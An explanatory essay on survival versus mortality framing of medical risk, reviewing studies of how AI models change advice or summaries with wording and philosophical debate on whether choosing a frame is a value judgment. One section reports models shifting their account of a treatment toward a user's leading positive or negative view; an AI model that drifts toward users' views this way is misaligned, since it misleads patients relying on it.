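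Pictures leave the most room for framing, because someone has to decide whether to color the 10 figures who die and leave the other 90 gray, or the reverse. Very small risks don't fit in a grid, since showing a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 figures. With a scale, someone has to decide where it ends. Freeman and colleagues ended theirs below 100%, because on a full scale most people's risk would have been too close to zero to see. They advise explaining the cutoff by describing the kind of person who would face the highest risk shown. People seemed to think the risk was lower when they saw it on the scale than when they read it as text, even though both versions gave the same death rates and comparisons by age.

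## How do AI systems respond to frames, and which frames do they pass on?

Many AI models give different advice depending on whether a user states a risk as a chance of success or a chance of failure. In a test of seven models, the advice changed in about a third of cases, though it almost never went from yes to no. Rewriting the question to include both chances removed nearly all of the difference. Researchers know much less about the frames AI systems use in their own answers. Two teams have measured the slant of AI-written summaries, but nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots quote a survival rate rather than a death rate.

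### GPT-4 and the lung cancer problem

In an early medical study, *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 on ten biases that psychologists had already found in doctors. They had the model play 500 clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work, and gave each one two versions of every case. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with newer models.

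In one case, GPT-4 recommended surgery for a lung cancer patient in 75% of answers when given survival figures and in 12% when given mortality figures, according to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. That gap of 63 percentage points is nearly twice the 34 points that earlier research found among physicians.

The specialties and other traits of the 500 clinicians made no significant difference, so the researchers were more or less asking one model the same question 500 times, and the result is narrower than it looks. The gap is much too large to be chance, but it comes from a single case worded two ways. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on the same case.

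Another of the ten tests checked whether GPT-4 accounts for how rare a disease is when it interprets a positive screening result, which doctors often forget to do. GPT-4 calculated the patient's risk correctly about 94% of the time, whether the disease was common or rare. So a model can calculate well with probabilities and still change its advice when the wording changes.

### Advice about success and failure

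In October 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues ran a much broader test, reported in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios of someone asking for advice about an important decision, with 60 each on health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each scenario appeared with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), each worded three ways, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

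In one health scenario, the user is considering a treatment that a doctor has recommended for a chronic condition. The gain wording says "There is a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive health outcome", and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third wording, meant to be neutral, also gives the chance of a positive outcome, so the main comparison leaves it out. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5. It received each prompt separately, so its answer to one wording could not affect its answer to another.

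The answer changed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%), but it switched between yes and no in only 42 (0.63%).

| Model | Answer changed | Switched between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
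| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the overall figure. The other six average about 27%.

Nearly all of the changes involved "uncertain". In 1,301 comparisons the model answered "uncertain" with the gain wording and "no" with the loss wording, and in another 681 its answer changed from "yes" to "uncertain". Only 129 changes to or from "uncertain" went the other way. The loss wording therefore made the answers less favorable, as it usually does with people, but mostly by one step. A user who hears "no" instead of "I'm not sure" may still make a different decision, so the 0.63% understates how much the wording could matter.

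The models also rated the same action 0.29 points riskier on the five-point scale under the loss wording. Three people compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced each answer. They rated the answers to the loss wording 0.27 points higher for how risky the action sounded and 0.32 points higher for how directly the answer told the user what to do.

Wording affected risk ratings more when success was unlikely. The difference was 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success and only 0.11 points at 80%. If this trend continues above 80%, wording would probably have little effect on how risky a model rates an operation that 90% of patients survive. But nobody has tested that, and the loss wording in this experiment never mentioned death. "It will not lead to a positive health outcome" could mean that the patient stays the same, which is much milder and less definite than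 "You will die."

Some of the answers might have changed even if the wording had stayed the same, because AI models don't always give the same answer twice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the models on 32 scenarios that had been rewritten to sound more like ordinary conversation, asking each question three times. Answers to identical questions disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the two wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time. Random variation therefore explains about a fifth of the disagreement between the two wordings.

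The same check shows that a model's score depends on how the researchers write the scenarios. With the conversational version, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer in 14.1% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, the reverse of their order in the main test. So the ranking in the table is less reliable than the general finding that every model responded to the wording.

A model may have reason to respond to the wording. Someone who writes that a treatment has a 40% chance of not working may already doubt it, and a good adviser might notice that. This is information leakage with the user as the speaker and the AI system as the listener. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested a different kind of cue by asking three chatbots for advice on 67 patients with brain aneurysms. None of them hedged when the case was written in the third person,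 but when an anxious patient described it in the first person, Claude declined to commit to a recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases.

But an anxious patient tells the chatbot something about how they feel, whereas the users in the test by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of their feelings apart from the wording of one sentence. If that sentence does reveal doubt, the system could ask about it and shouldn't have to guess from the grammar. Most of the scenarios don't say what the user wants, so the test can measure how consistent the models are but not how good their advice is.

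### Stating both probabilities in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways to make the advice more consistent, using the same three models and 32 scenarios. The first rewrote the user's sentence to give both probabilities. Whichever wording the user had chosen, the model received "The probability that it will lead to a positive outcome is 60%", followed by the 40% probability that it will not. The second kept the user's wording and added an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively.

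| Prompt | Answer changed | Difference in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| User's wording | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| User's wording plus the instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.01 |

Stating both probabilities worked far better because, once the sentence is rewritten, the model receives the same text whether the user began with the chance of success or the chance of failure. The remaining 6.7% is about what the researchers got by asking an identical question twice. The model itself may be just as sensitive to framing as before.

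It is good engineering because a developer can add it without retraining the model, but that doesn't show that the rewritten sentence is neutral. People who read both numbers often chose much like those who read only the survival rate, and a model might likewise give the same advice as it would for the gain wording. The rewritten sentence always puts success first, so the order could also affect the advice. Zhang and colleagues report how often the advice changed, but not whether the rewritten sentence moved it toward "yes" or "no".

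The instruction is a better test of whether a model can ignore a frame, and the models mostly couldn't, since it removed only about a third of the changes. Leong's students also had trouble ignoring the frame when they knew that a computer had picked the words.

Rewriting a real user's question is also harder than rewriting a template, because subtracting one outcome's probability from 100% gives the other's only when exactly one of the two must happen. The researchers had people check this for every pair of statements, and a developer's software would have to check it for whatever users type.

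### Do reasoning models ignore the frame?

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before they answer, while conversational models answer straight away. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models of both kinds and concluded that reasoning models are insensitive to gain-loss framing and conversational models are highly sensitive to it. However, GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its answer in 33.4% of comparisons in the advice test.

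The two tests are less alike than they sound. Ge and colleagues ran a risky-choice test with three pairs of bets. In the gain version of one pair, the model chose between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a sure $3,500. In the loss version, it chose between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $3,500. Winning money and losing it are different outcomes, so the loss version isn't the same choice reworded, and a rational person could answer the two differently.

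Under their measure of consistency, the answer should change between the two versions. The bet is worth $4,000 on average, so a model that goes by averages should take it when the money is a gain and refuse it when the money is a loss. A model gets a perfect score if it chooses the bet in one version exactly as often as it chooses the sure option in the other.

A decision maker can score well on this measure and still show the classic framing effect. In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure program when they read about lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when they read about lives lost. Those figures are 6 points apart, so these participants would score 94% for consistency. This may be why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that their 360 human participants seemed much less affected by framing than the conversational models.

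Other data in the study better support their conclusion about reasoning models. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the choices that maximize average winnings, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models. The researchers also compared open models that share a design but differ in training, and the versions trained for mathematical reasoning came much closer to maximizing average winnings. The reasoning models seem to have multiplied each payoff by its probability and picked the better result, which leaves little room for wording to affect their choices.

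That method doesn't help with most of the questions in the advice test. A 60% chance that a treatment will lead to "a positive health outcome" can't be multiplied by anything until someone decides how good the outcome is and how bad the side effects are. Without a calculation, even a reasoning model has to use judgment, which a phrase like "will not lead to" can affect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took both tests, which helps to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. It behaved like the other reasoning models when it chose between bets, but it changed its advice in 32.6% of comparisons in the main advice test and 14.1% in the conversational version. The task therefore probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. (GPT-5 itself took only the advice test, though the closely related GPT-5.1 was among the reasoning models that chose between bets.)

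The permitted answers also differed. The advice test allowed "uncertain", while the bets forced a choice between A and B. Almost every change in the advice test involved "uncertain". A forced choice can hide a shift that is too small to change the answer.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found this in another risky-choice test of Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. On a problem modeled on the standard framing experiments, Jev picked the sure option 100% of the time with gain wording and 97% with loss wording, but the average probability it gave to the gamble was 34 percentage points higher with the loss wording. In an edited version of the problem, Jev always picked the sure option, but the loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points. Software that used Jev's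 probabilities could act on both shifts, which software that read only its choices would miss.

Researchers could test how much the answer format matters by rerunning the advice scenarios without the "uncertain" option and letting the models decline to choose between the bets. Until someone does this, it is safer to say that reasoning models resist framing when a calculation gives the answer than that they resist it in general.

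### Reading more before choosing

An AI system often looks up more information before it answers, which might make the original wording less important. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, examined this in November 2026 by giving another risky-choice test to six models that answered without a reasoning step. Four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option kept a third of what was at risk, and the gamble kept either all of it or none.

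Before choosing, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven cards about the options, covering details such as cost, side effects and the worst case. In a separate condition, it read no cards. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option with gain wording than with loss wording.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
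| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, all six models showed a large framing effect. Two cards reduced it in every model, but the models differed after that. With four cards, the wording hardly affected GPT-4.1, but it affected GPT-4o-mini slightly more than with no cards.

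The cards may have reduced the effect without making the model less sensitive to the wording. Most of them gave drawbacks of the gamble, which could have made the model less likely to gamble under the loss wording and so narrowed the gap between the wordings. The prompt also changed from one step to two when cards became available, which could account for part of the drop between no cards and two cards.

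Many models also saw both kinds of wording, because the card on benefits described what each option would keep and the card on the worst case described what it would lose. GPT-4o-mini did not improve as it read more, which suggests that reading both is not enough to cancel a frame. The cards may have worked less reliably than the fix in the advice test because that fix replaced the user's one-sided sentence, while the cards only added to it.

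After reading cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except one, including those that described losses of money, equipment and forest. The exception was the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain", where they chose it 73% and 66% of the time. When Chandramouli and Gernand excluded the outbreak, the gap between the wordings was 3 percentage points or less for both models.

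There are at least two possible reasons. The word "die" may have a stronger effect than "lost". Or the models may have matched the outbreak to the disease problem in many textbooks, which it closely resembles, and repeated the answer that people usually give. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which is right. If the first is right, the advice test, which described only outcomes that "will not" happen, probably underestimates the effect of a death rate.

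### Do answers follow the user's wording?

A user's wording might affect what a model reports as fact, as well as what it decides. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested this by asking eight models about treatments in opposite ways, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" They supplied the same summaries of clinical trials with each wording. Another AI model then judged whether each answer reported that the treatment raised, lowered or did not change the relevant outcome, or left the effect uncertain.

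Answers to the two opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for answers to the same positive question asked twice. The wording reduced agreement by about 4 percentage points, a difference that is reliable over 6,614 pairs of questions but small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency.

The difference grew when the user stayed positive or negative over several messages. In the positive conversations, the user asked how effective the treatment was, mentioned a friend's good experience, suggested that the treatment must be safe, and then thanked the model for recommending it. In the negative conversations, every message was negative. Agreement between a positive and a negative conversation was 70.7%, compared with 78.4% between two positive ones.

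These are leading questions, not complementary probabilities, so they provide little evidence about how models respond to survival and mortality rates. They do suggest that a model can shift toward the user's view of a treatment even when it has been given the evidence, but they don't show whether it also adopts the user's frame. A chatbot could correctly tell every user that a treatment works and still quote survival to those who ask about survival and deaths to those who ask about deaths. Yun and colleagues found that the overlap in the numbers cited was similar for opposite questions and repeated ones, but they did not count how many of the numbers described each outcome.

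### Framing in AI-written summaries

The closest research on what AI systems write concerns summaries. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarize product reviews and news interviews. They labeled each original and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases, on average across the models.

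Few of these changes were from positive to negative or the reverse. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks the changes down for four models. The most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, so the summaries tended to be less enthusiastic than the reviews. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries presented a negative review as positive. In news interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

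The labels are rough. GPT-4o-mini alone assigned them, and one of the paper's peer reviewers objected that a single label can't capture the many texts that contain both praise and criticism. If a mixed review is near the line between positive and neutral, a small change in emphasis can change its label. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) reworded 1,000 real sentences to sound more positive or negative and asked people and eleven models to judge them. All the models reacted to the rewording much as people did, but GPT models matched people least well, which is another reason to be cautious about the labels.

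These problems affect the exact percentage more than the general finding. In their reply to the reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report results for two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B. The label changed in 27.8% of Qwen's review summaries and 45.9% of its news summaries, and in 26.5% and 41.9% of Gemma's. The newer models were no better at keeping the tone of the original, though both are fairly small.

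Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, reached a similar conclusion about news with a different method. They measured how often summaries written by 27 models and by people contained framing, meaning selective emphasis or omission. The AI summaries often contained more framing than the human ones, and the rates were higher than usual in summaries about science and public health.

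Neither study measured whether a summary kept the outcome named in its source. If an article says that 10% of patients died and the summary says that 90% survived, an AI model might well label both as neutral. A summary could also be much gloomier than its source while quoting the same death rate. The research shows that AI systems don't reliably pass on the slant of what they read, so it's plausible that they sometimes swap one frame for the other, but the research doesn't show how often.

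### Do readers' choices follow?

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether the summaries affect people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI-written summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means summary readers were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

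The researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the framing a great deal, such as from negative to positive. We would expect people to be keener to buy headphones after reading a good review than after reading a bad one. Few summaries change the framing that much, so the average summary must have a far smaller effect than 32 points. The summaries also left out details from the reviews, so the two groups were not reading equivalent descriptions.

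Better evidence on numerical frames comes from experiments on people, in which researchers wrote the wording. A death rate presumably has the same kind of effect when a chatbot writes it. But the size of the effect could differ, because users can immediately ask a chatbot for the survival rate and may trust it more or less than they trust a doctor.

### How to measure the choice of frame

Sometimes a developer fixes the frame, so there is no choice by the model to measure. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) includes a prompt for a system that predicts whether a patient will be alive at the next hospital visit. The model must give a mortality probability and then a survival probability, and the two must sum to exactly 1.00. An ordinary chatbot answering a patient has no such template, so the frame depends on the model, the user's question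 and whatever the model has read.

A direct test would start with operations whose survival and death rates are complements for the same patients over the same period. The researchers would give a chatbot both rates in a short report, so that it couldn't choose a frame merely because it knew only one number. They would then ask about each operation in several ways:

- "How risky is this operation?", which names neither outcome.
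- "What are my chances of surviving it?"
- "What are my chances of dying?"
- "My surgeon says 10% of patients die. Should I have it?", and the same question with 90% survival.

The neutral question would show which frame the system uses when the user hasn't suggested one. The questions about surviving and dying would show how far it echoes the user. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot gives the survival rate first in 70% of its answers to the neutral question, 95% of its answers to the question about surviving and 25% of its answers to the question about dying. This chatbot leans toward survival by default, and the user's wording can change the share of survival-first answers by 70 percentage points. Some echoing is just answering the question, since a person who asks about dying should be told the chance of dying. Measuring how often the system also gives the other number would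 reveal more.

Researchers could adapt an existing manual to code chatbots' answers. *Towards The Automatic Coding of Medical Transcripts to Improve Patient-Centered Communication* (2021) describes a manual that researchers use to classify what doctors say to patients about their prognosis, and one of its eleven codes is for "double framing" of survival or curability estimates. For chatbots, coders would also need to record which number comes first, how often each outcome appears and whether any conversion between survival and mortality is correct. They should ask each question many times, because a model that mentions survival in seven answers out of ten would look consistent if they asked only once.

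The researchers should vary the information about the operation as well as the question. If the report gave only a death rate, they could see whether the chatbot repeats it or converts it to a survival rate. They could also change how many patients survive without the operation, to see whether the chatbot's choice of frame indicates how good the operation is, as the speakers' choices did in McKenzie and Nelson's experiment. Even if it doesn't, a patient may still assume that it does.

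The last step is to find out whether the frame changes what readers decide. Researchers could take one real chatbot answer, make a copy that differs only in its frame, and randomly assign readers to the two versions. This would be better than comparing the chatbot's real answers, because an answer that quotes deaths may also be longer or include more warnings. If half of one group would have the operation, researchers would need nearly 400 readers in each group to be fairly sure of detecting a 10-point difference. A third group could read both numbers. Letting all readers ask the chatbot a follow-up question would show how many ask for the missing number unprompted.

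## Is the choice of frame a value judgment that an AI system cannot avoid?

An AI system that tells a patient the odds has to use some frame, and which frame is better for patients depends partly on what they value. But the frame doesn't necessarily express a value. A system might quote survival rates because its developer wanted more patients to have surgery, or because its developer followed a style guide that favors the larger number, and the patient would read the same sentence either way.

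Philosophers have argued about a similar question in science since the 1950s. Some defend the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging and reporting evidence. The best-known argument against it starts from the possibility that a scientist's conclusion is wrong.

### How sure is sure enough?

Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because people could die if we were wrong. We would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Tests can show how likely a mistake is, but not how much worse a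 death is than a broken buckle.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, calls this problem inductive risk, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists face it throughout their research, and uses dioxin, a pollutant that causes cancer in rats, as an example. Scientists disagreed about whether small doses are harmless, and the rat experiments could not settle the question because a study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect one extra cancer per hundred rats.

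Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. The higher limits probably protect people too little if there is no safe dose, while the American limits are probably too strict if there is one. Douglas argues that scientists who can foresee such consequences have the same duty as anyone else to weigh them.

### Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to others

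Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it.

Jeffrey imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. If scientists declare the batch safe or unsafe, they impose one standard on two decisions that need different ones.

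Suppose that giving a clean vaccine brings a benefit B, giving a contaminated one does harm H, and the batch has a probability p of being clean. Giving the vaccine is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H)

To use made-up ratios, if the harm to the child would be 999 times the benefit, the physician needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the batch is clean. The veterinarian needs to be more than 95% sure if the harm to the monkey would be 19 times the benefit. When scientists report a 99% probability that the batch is clean, the veterinarian goes ahead and the physician doesn't. The scientists don't have to judge how much worse it would be to harm a child than a monkey.

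Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

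*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) offers a more flexible defense, in which scientists can weaken a claim until they have practically no doubt about it. If a study can't show that the death rate is 10%, they can say it is between 6% and 15%, or that nobody knows. Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which is to report a probability when the evidence supports one and otherwise something vaguer, such as a range or an order of magnitude. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* objects that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims.

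Dressel (2022) writes that the value-free ideal has lost a lot of support, and that many specialists now reject it. It still has defenders. Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, argues for aiming at the ideal, in the tradition of Jeffrey's reply. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, argue that a standard of evidence based on social values is just as open to the charge of being arbitrary.

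Even if Jeffrey and Betz are right, someone who follows their advice when answering a patient's question about an operation must still put a probability or a range into words. The same range can be stated as "between 6% and 15% die" or "between 85% and 94% survive". Steele comes closer to this problem in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, arguing that science advisers make value judgments partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

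Little work addresses inductive risk in AI. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a taxonomy of epistemic risks from language models, cites a 2025 manuscript by Nadia and Ton Blackshaw about inductive risk in retrosynthesis, the process of working out how to make a molecule by reasoning backward from it. Nobody seems to have published on inductive risk in how a language model words a probability.

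### Accuracy does not favor either frame

A developer might hope that training a system for accuracy would also settle which frame it uses. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Score if the patient lives | Score if the patient dies |
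|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of survival | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 10% chance of death | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The scores match for any probability. If p is the stated chance of survival, and x is 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, then

(p − x)² = ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

If 90% of patients survive, a system that gives the correct probability gets an average Brier score of 0.09, whether it states the chance of survival or the chance of death. A system that gives an 80% chance of survival or a 20% chance of death gets a worse average score, 0.10. The Brier score therefore rewards more accurate probabilities but doesn't favor either frame. The choice of frame must come from something else, such as the text the system learned from or the way the user asked the question.

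### The argument in three premises

The case for calling the frame a value judgment can be set out like this:

1. An AI system that answers a question about a risk has to name one outcome, or name one before the other.
2. Its choice predictably changes what some people decide.
3. Which of those decisions are better depends on values as well as facts.

If these are true, nobody can say which frame is better for patients without making a value judgment.

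The first premise is close to Thaler and Sunstein's claim that every message has some frame. A chatbot could avoid naming an outcome by calling the operation "fairly safe", but that is a more obvious value judgment than any percentage, because the chatbot would be deciding how much risk is acceptable. It could also refuse to answer and send the patient back to the surgeon, who would have to choose a frame.

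Frames predictably change some decisions but not others. Describing outcomes as survival rates makes surgery more appealing, but the evidence on medication is weaker, and death rates can make a new drug look better. A developer would need to know which option a frame favors in each kind of case, though the effect on surgery is foreseeable. McNeil and colleagues suggested in 1982 that doctors and patients who knew about such effects might be less biased by them.

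### What the frame changes for 1,000 patients

The 1982 figures show why values matter. Suppose that 1,000 lung cancer patients choose as the people in that experiment did when they knew the treatments' names. In the mortality frame, 56% choose surgery, and in the survival frame, 82% do. The survival frame therefore moves a net 260 patients from radiation to surgery. If the treatments then work as the problem described, these are the results:

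| Among 1,000 patients | Mortality frame | Survival frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose surgery | 560 | 820 | 260 more |
| Die during treatment | 56 | 82 | 26 more |
| Alive after one year | 720 | 696 | 23 fewer |
| Alive after five years | 287 | 318 | 31 more |

(The differences come from unrounded figures. Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, puts the shift at 29 percentage points instead of 26, which would make each difference about a tenth larger.)

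The survival frame leads more people to choose surgery, so more die during treatment but more are alive five years later. If patients die at a steady rate between the first and fifth years, the two treatments have equal numbers of survivors after about 2.7 years. A patient who most wants to see her daughter finish a two-year course therefore has a reason to choose radiation, while one who most wants to see his 13-year-old turn 18 has a reason to choose surgery.

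Adding up the years that everyone lives also involves a value judgment, because it counts a distant year as equal to next year. Several of the patients in the 1978 interviews would have disagreed with that judgment. The life expectancy figures in the experiment favored surgery, but the gain comes only after the first five years. If patients die at an even rate within each period, the 260 who switch to surgery live about nine fewer years in total during those first five years.

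An AI system could ask patients what they want and choose a frame to suit their answers. The choice would still depend on values, but they would be the patient's. Gigerenzer says that Thaler and Sunstein doubt that asking works, because people's answers may depend on the wording of the question. That is a reason to ask in several ways.

These numbers show why the choice of frame matters, but we can't use them to predict what a chatbot would do, because the 1982 experiment had limits and treatment results have changed since.

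### Influence without judgment

Many things influence patients without anyone making a moral judgment. A surgeon's confident manner may persuade people to have an operation, but that confidence is not a judgment that five-year survival matters more than the risk of dying next week. A language model may not hold values, so it seems odd to say it judges anything.

Betz draws a related distinction between the claim that scientists can't avoid relying on values and the claim that they ought to rely on them when their choices affect people. To challenge the first claim, he imagines a scientist who settles an open question by rolling a die. It is hard to say which moral view the scientist has accepted by doing so.

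A developer who has never thought about frames has not judged that more patients should have surgery. But a developer who knows about the framing experiments and can change the system needs a reason to leave it unchanged, and a good reason has to consider what happens to patients. So the argument doesn't require the model to hold values, as long as some person can foresee the effects and act on them.

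This goes beyond Douglas's argument. Inductive risk is about the harm that errors do, but a frame affects patients even when the 10% figure is right. In the choice of frame, values play a role more like the one Douglas calls direct, as when ethics rules forbid an experiment on people however useful its results would be.

Defenders of the value-free ideal already accept that kind of role for values. Betz defines the ideal as a rule about how scientists justify their findings, and saying "90% survive" instead of "10% die" doesn't justify either number. A system could therefore follow the ideal in estimating a risk and still need values to choose the words. But Betz defends the ideal partly because people can't choose freely if the findings they rely on are full of experts' moral assumptions. A developer who picked a frame to steer patients toward surgery would cause the same problem without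 changing any finding.

### A fixed rule or a coin toss

If the frame doesn't have to express a value, perhaps a developer could choose it with a simple rule and convert every risk to one frame, such as survival. Two patients with the same odds would then read the same sentence. The developer would be doing this conversion for patients because Tversky and Kahneman found that people don't do it on their own.

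A rule like this makes the system consistent but leaves open which frame it should use. In the example, 820 patients choose surgery if the rule is to use the survival frame, and 560 do if the rule is to use the mortality frame. Someone can follow either rule without thinking about values, but anyone who defends one as better for patients has to compare the extra deaths during treatment with the extra survivors at five years.

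Scientists have a convention with the same weakness. They often accept a result if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time, which Rudner describes as being willing to make a mistake one time in twenty. He quotes a statistics textbook that says there is no strict theoretical reason for the usual cutoffs. Douglas cites Carl Cranor's argument that scientists who follow these conventions miss too many toxic chemicals, and that a missed hazard is worse for society than a false alarm. Cranor has to weigh these consequences to criticize the 5% rule, even though a scientist can apply it without doing so.

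Tossing a coin for each patient is the nearest thing to Betz's die. On average, 690 of the 1,000 patients would then choose surgery. Compared with quoting survival to everyone, about 13 fewer would die during treatment and about 16 fewer would be alive after five years. The coin doesn't favor surgery, but choosing to toss it has consequences, as any other policy does. Two patients with the same illness and the same wishes may also end up with different treatments because of how a coin landed. A researcher measuring the effect of frames has a good reason to accept that, but a hospital that just wants to avoid choosing a frame doesn't.

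### Giving both numbers

Yeo thinks that doctors should usually give both numbers, as in "90 survive and 10 die", or at least add "exactly" if they give only one. Either adds only a word or two. Critics object that the doctor still has to put one number first. Yeo replies that the evidence is against the order making a difference, and that doctors should presume a wording doesn't mislead until somebody shows that it does.

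An AI system that states both outcomes must still put one first. If Yeo is right that the order doesn't change what people decide, stating both is the best answer to the argument that the system cannot avoid a value judgment. Trials of mixed frames have provided little evidence about order, so this remains uncertain.

However, a mixed frame isn't neutral in its effects. In most of the trials, people who read both numbers chose much like people who read only survival rates. If the 1,000 patients did the same, nearly 820 would have surgery, far more than if they read only mortality rates. Someone who thinks early deaths matter most could object to that result.

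But a developer can justify the mixed frame without wanting that result. Giving both numbers makes it clearer to patients what they are agreeing to, and people who disagree about surgery can still agree that this is good. Respect for a patient's understanding is also a value, but the developer can act on it without deciding whether five-year survival is worth the danger of the operation.

### Letting the facts decide

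A developer might avoid a value judgment by choosing whichever frame people understand best. Yeo argues against single frames partly on these grounds, relying on Mandel's finding that people often read a number as a minimum. In one of Mandel's experiments, 64% of people said they read the numbers in incomplete descriptions this way, and 30% said they read them as exact. In another, 67.7% switched between the disease problem's two programs when the numbers came with "at least", but 73.3% chose consistently when they came with "exactly".

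If patients read numbers as minimums, one frame can mislead them more than the other. "At least 10 of 100 die" could mean anything from 10 to 100 deaths, while "at least 90 survive" could mean only 0 to 10. Yeo considers the extreme case of a patient who thinks every number in the range is equally likely. That patient would expect an average of 55 deaths in the mortality frame and 5 in the survival frame. The true figure is 10, so the survival frame misleads less. For an operation that only 10% of patients survive, the mortality frame would mislead less. The resulting rule is to name the more likely outcome.

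Yeo admits that some researchers have failed to replicate the finding that framing effects depend on this reading, but argues that a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify adding a word.

In the COVID-19 experiment, people copied a risk correctly more often when it was given as a number of deaths, even though nearly everyone would survive. The mortality frame may therefore help people get the number right, while the survival frame may be less likely to exaggerate the danger. If both findings hold for the same patients, somebody has to decide which misunderstanding is worse. Overestimating the danger could lead a patient to refuse a good operation, while failing to notice a small risk could lead a patient to accept a bad one.

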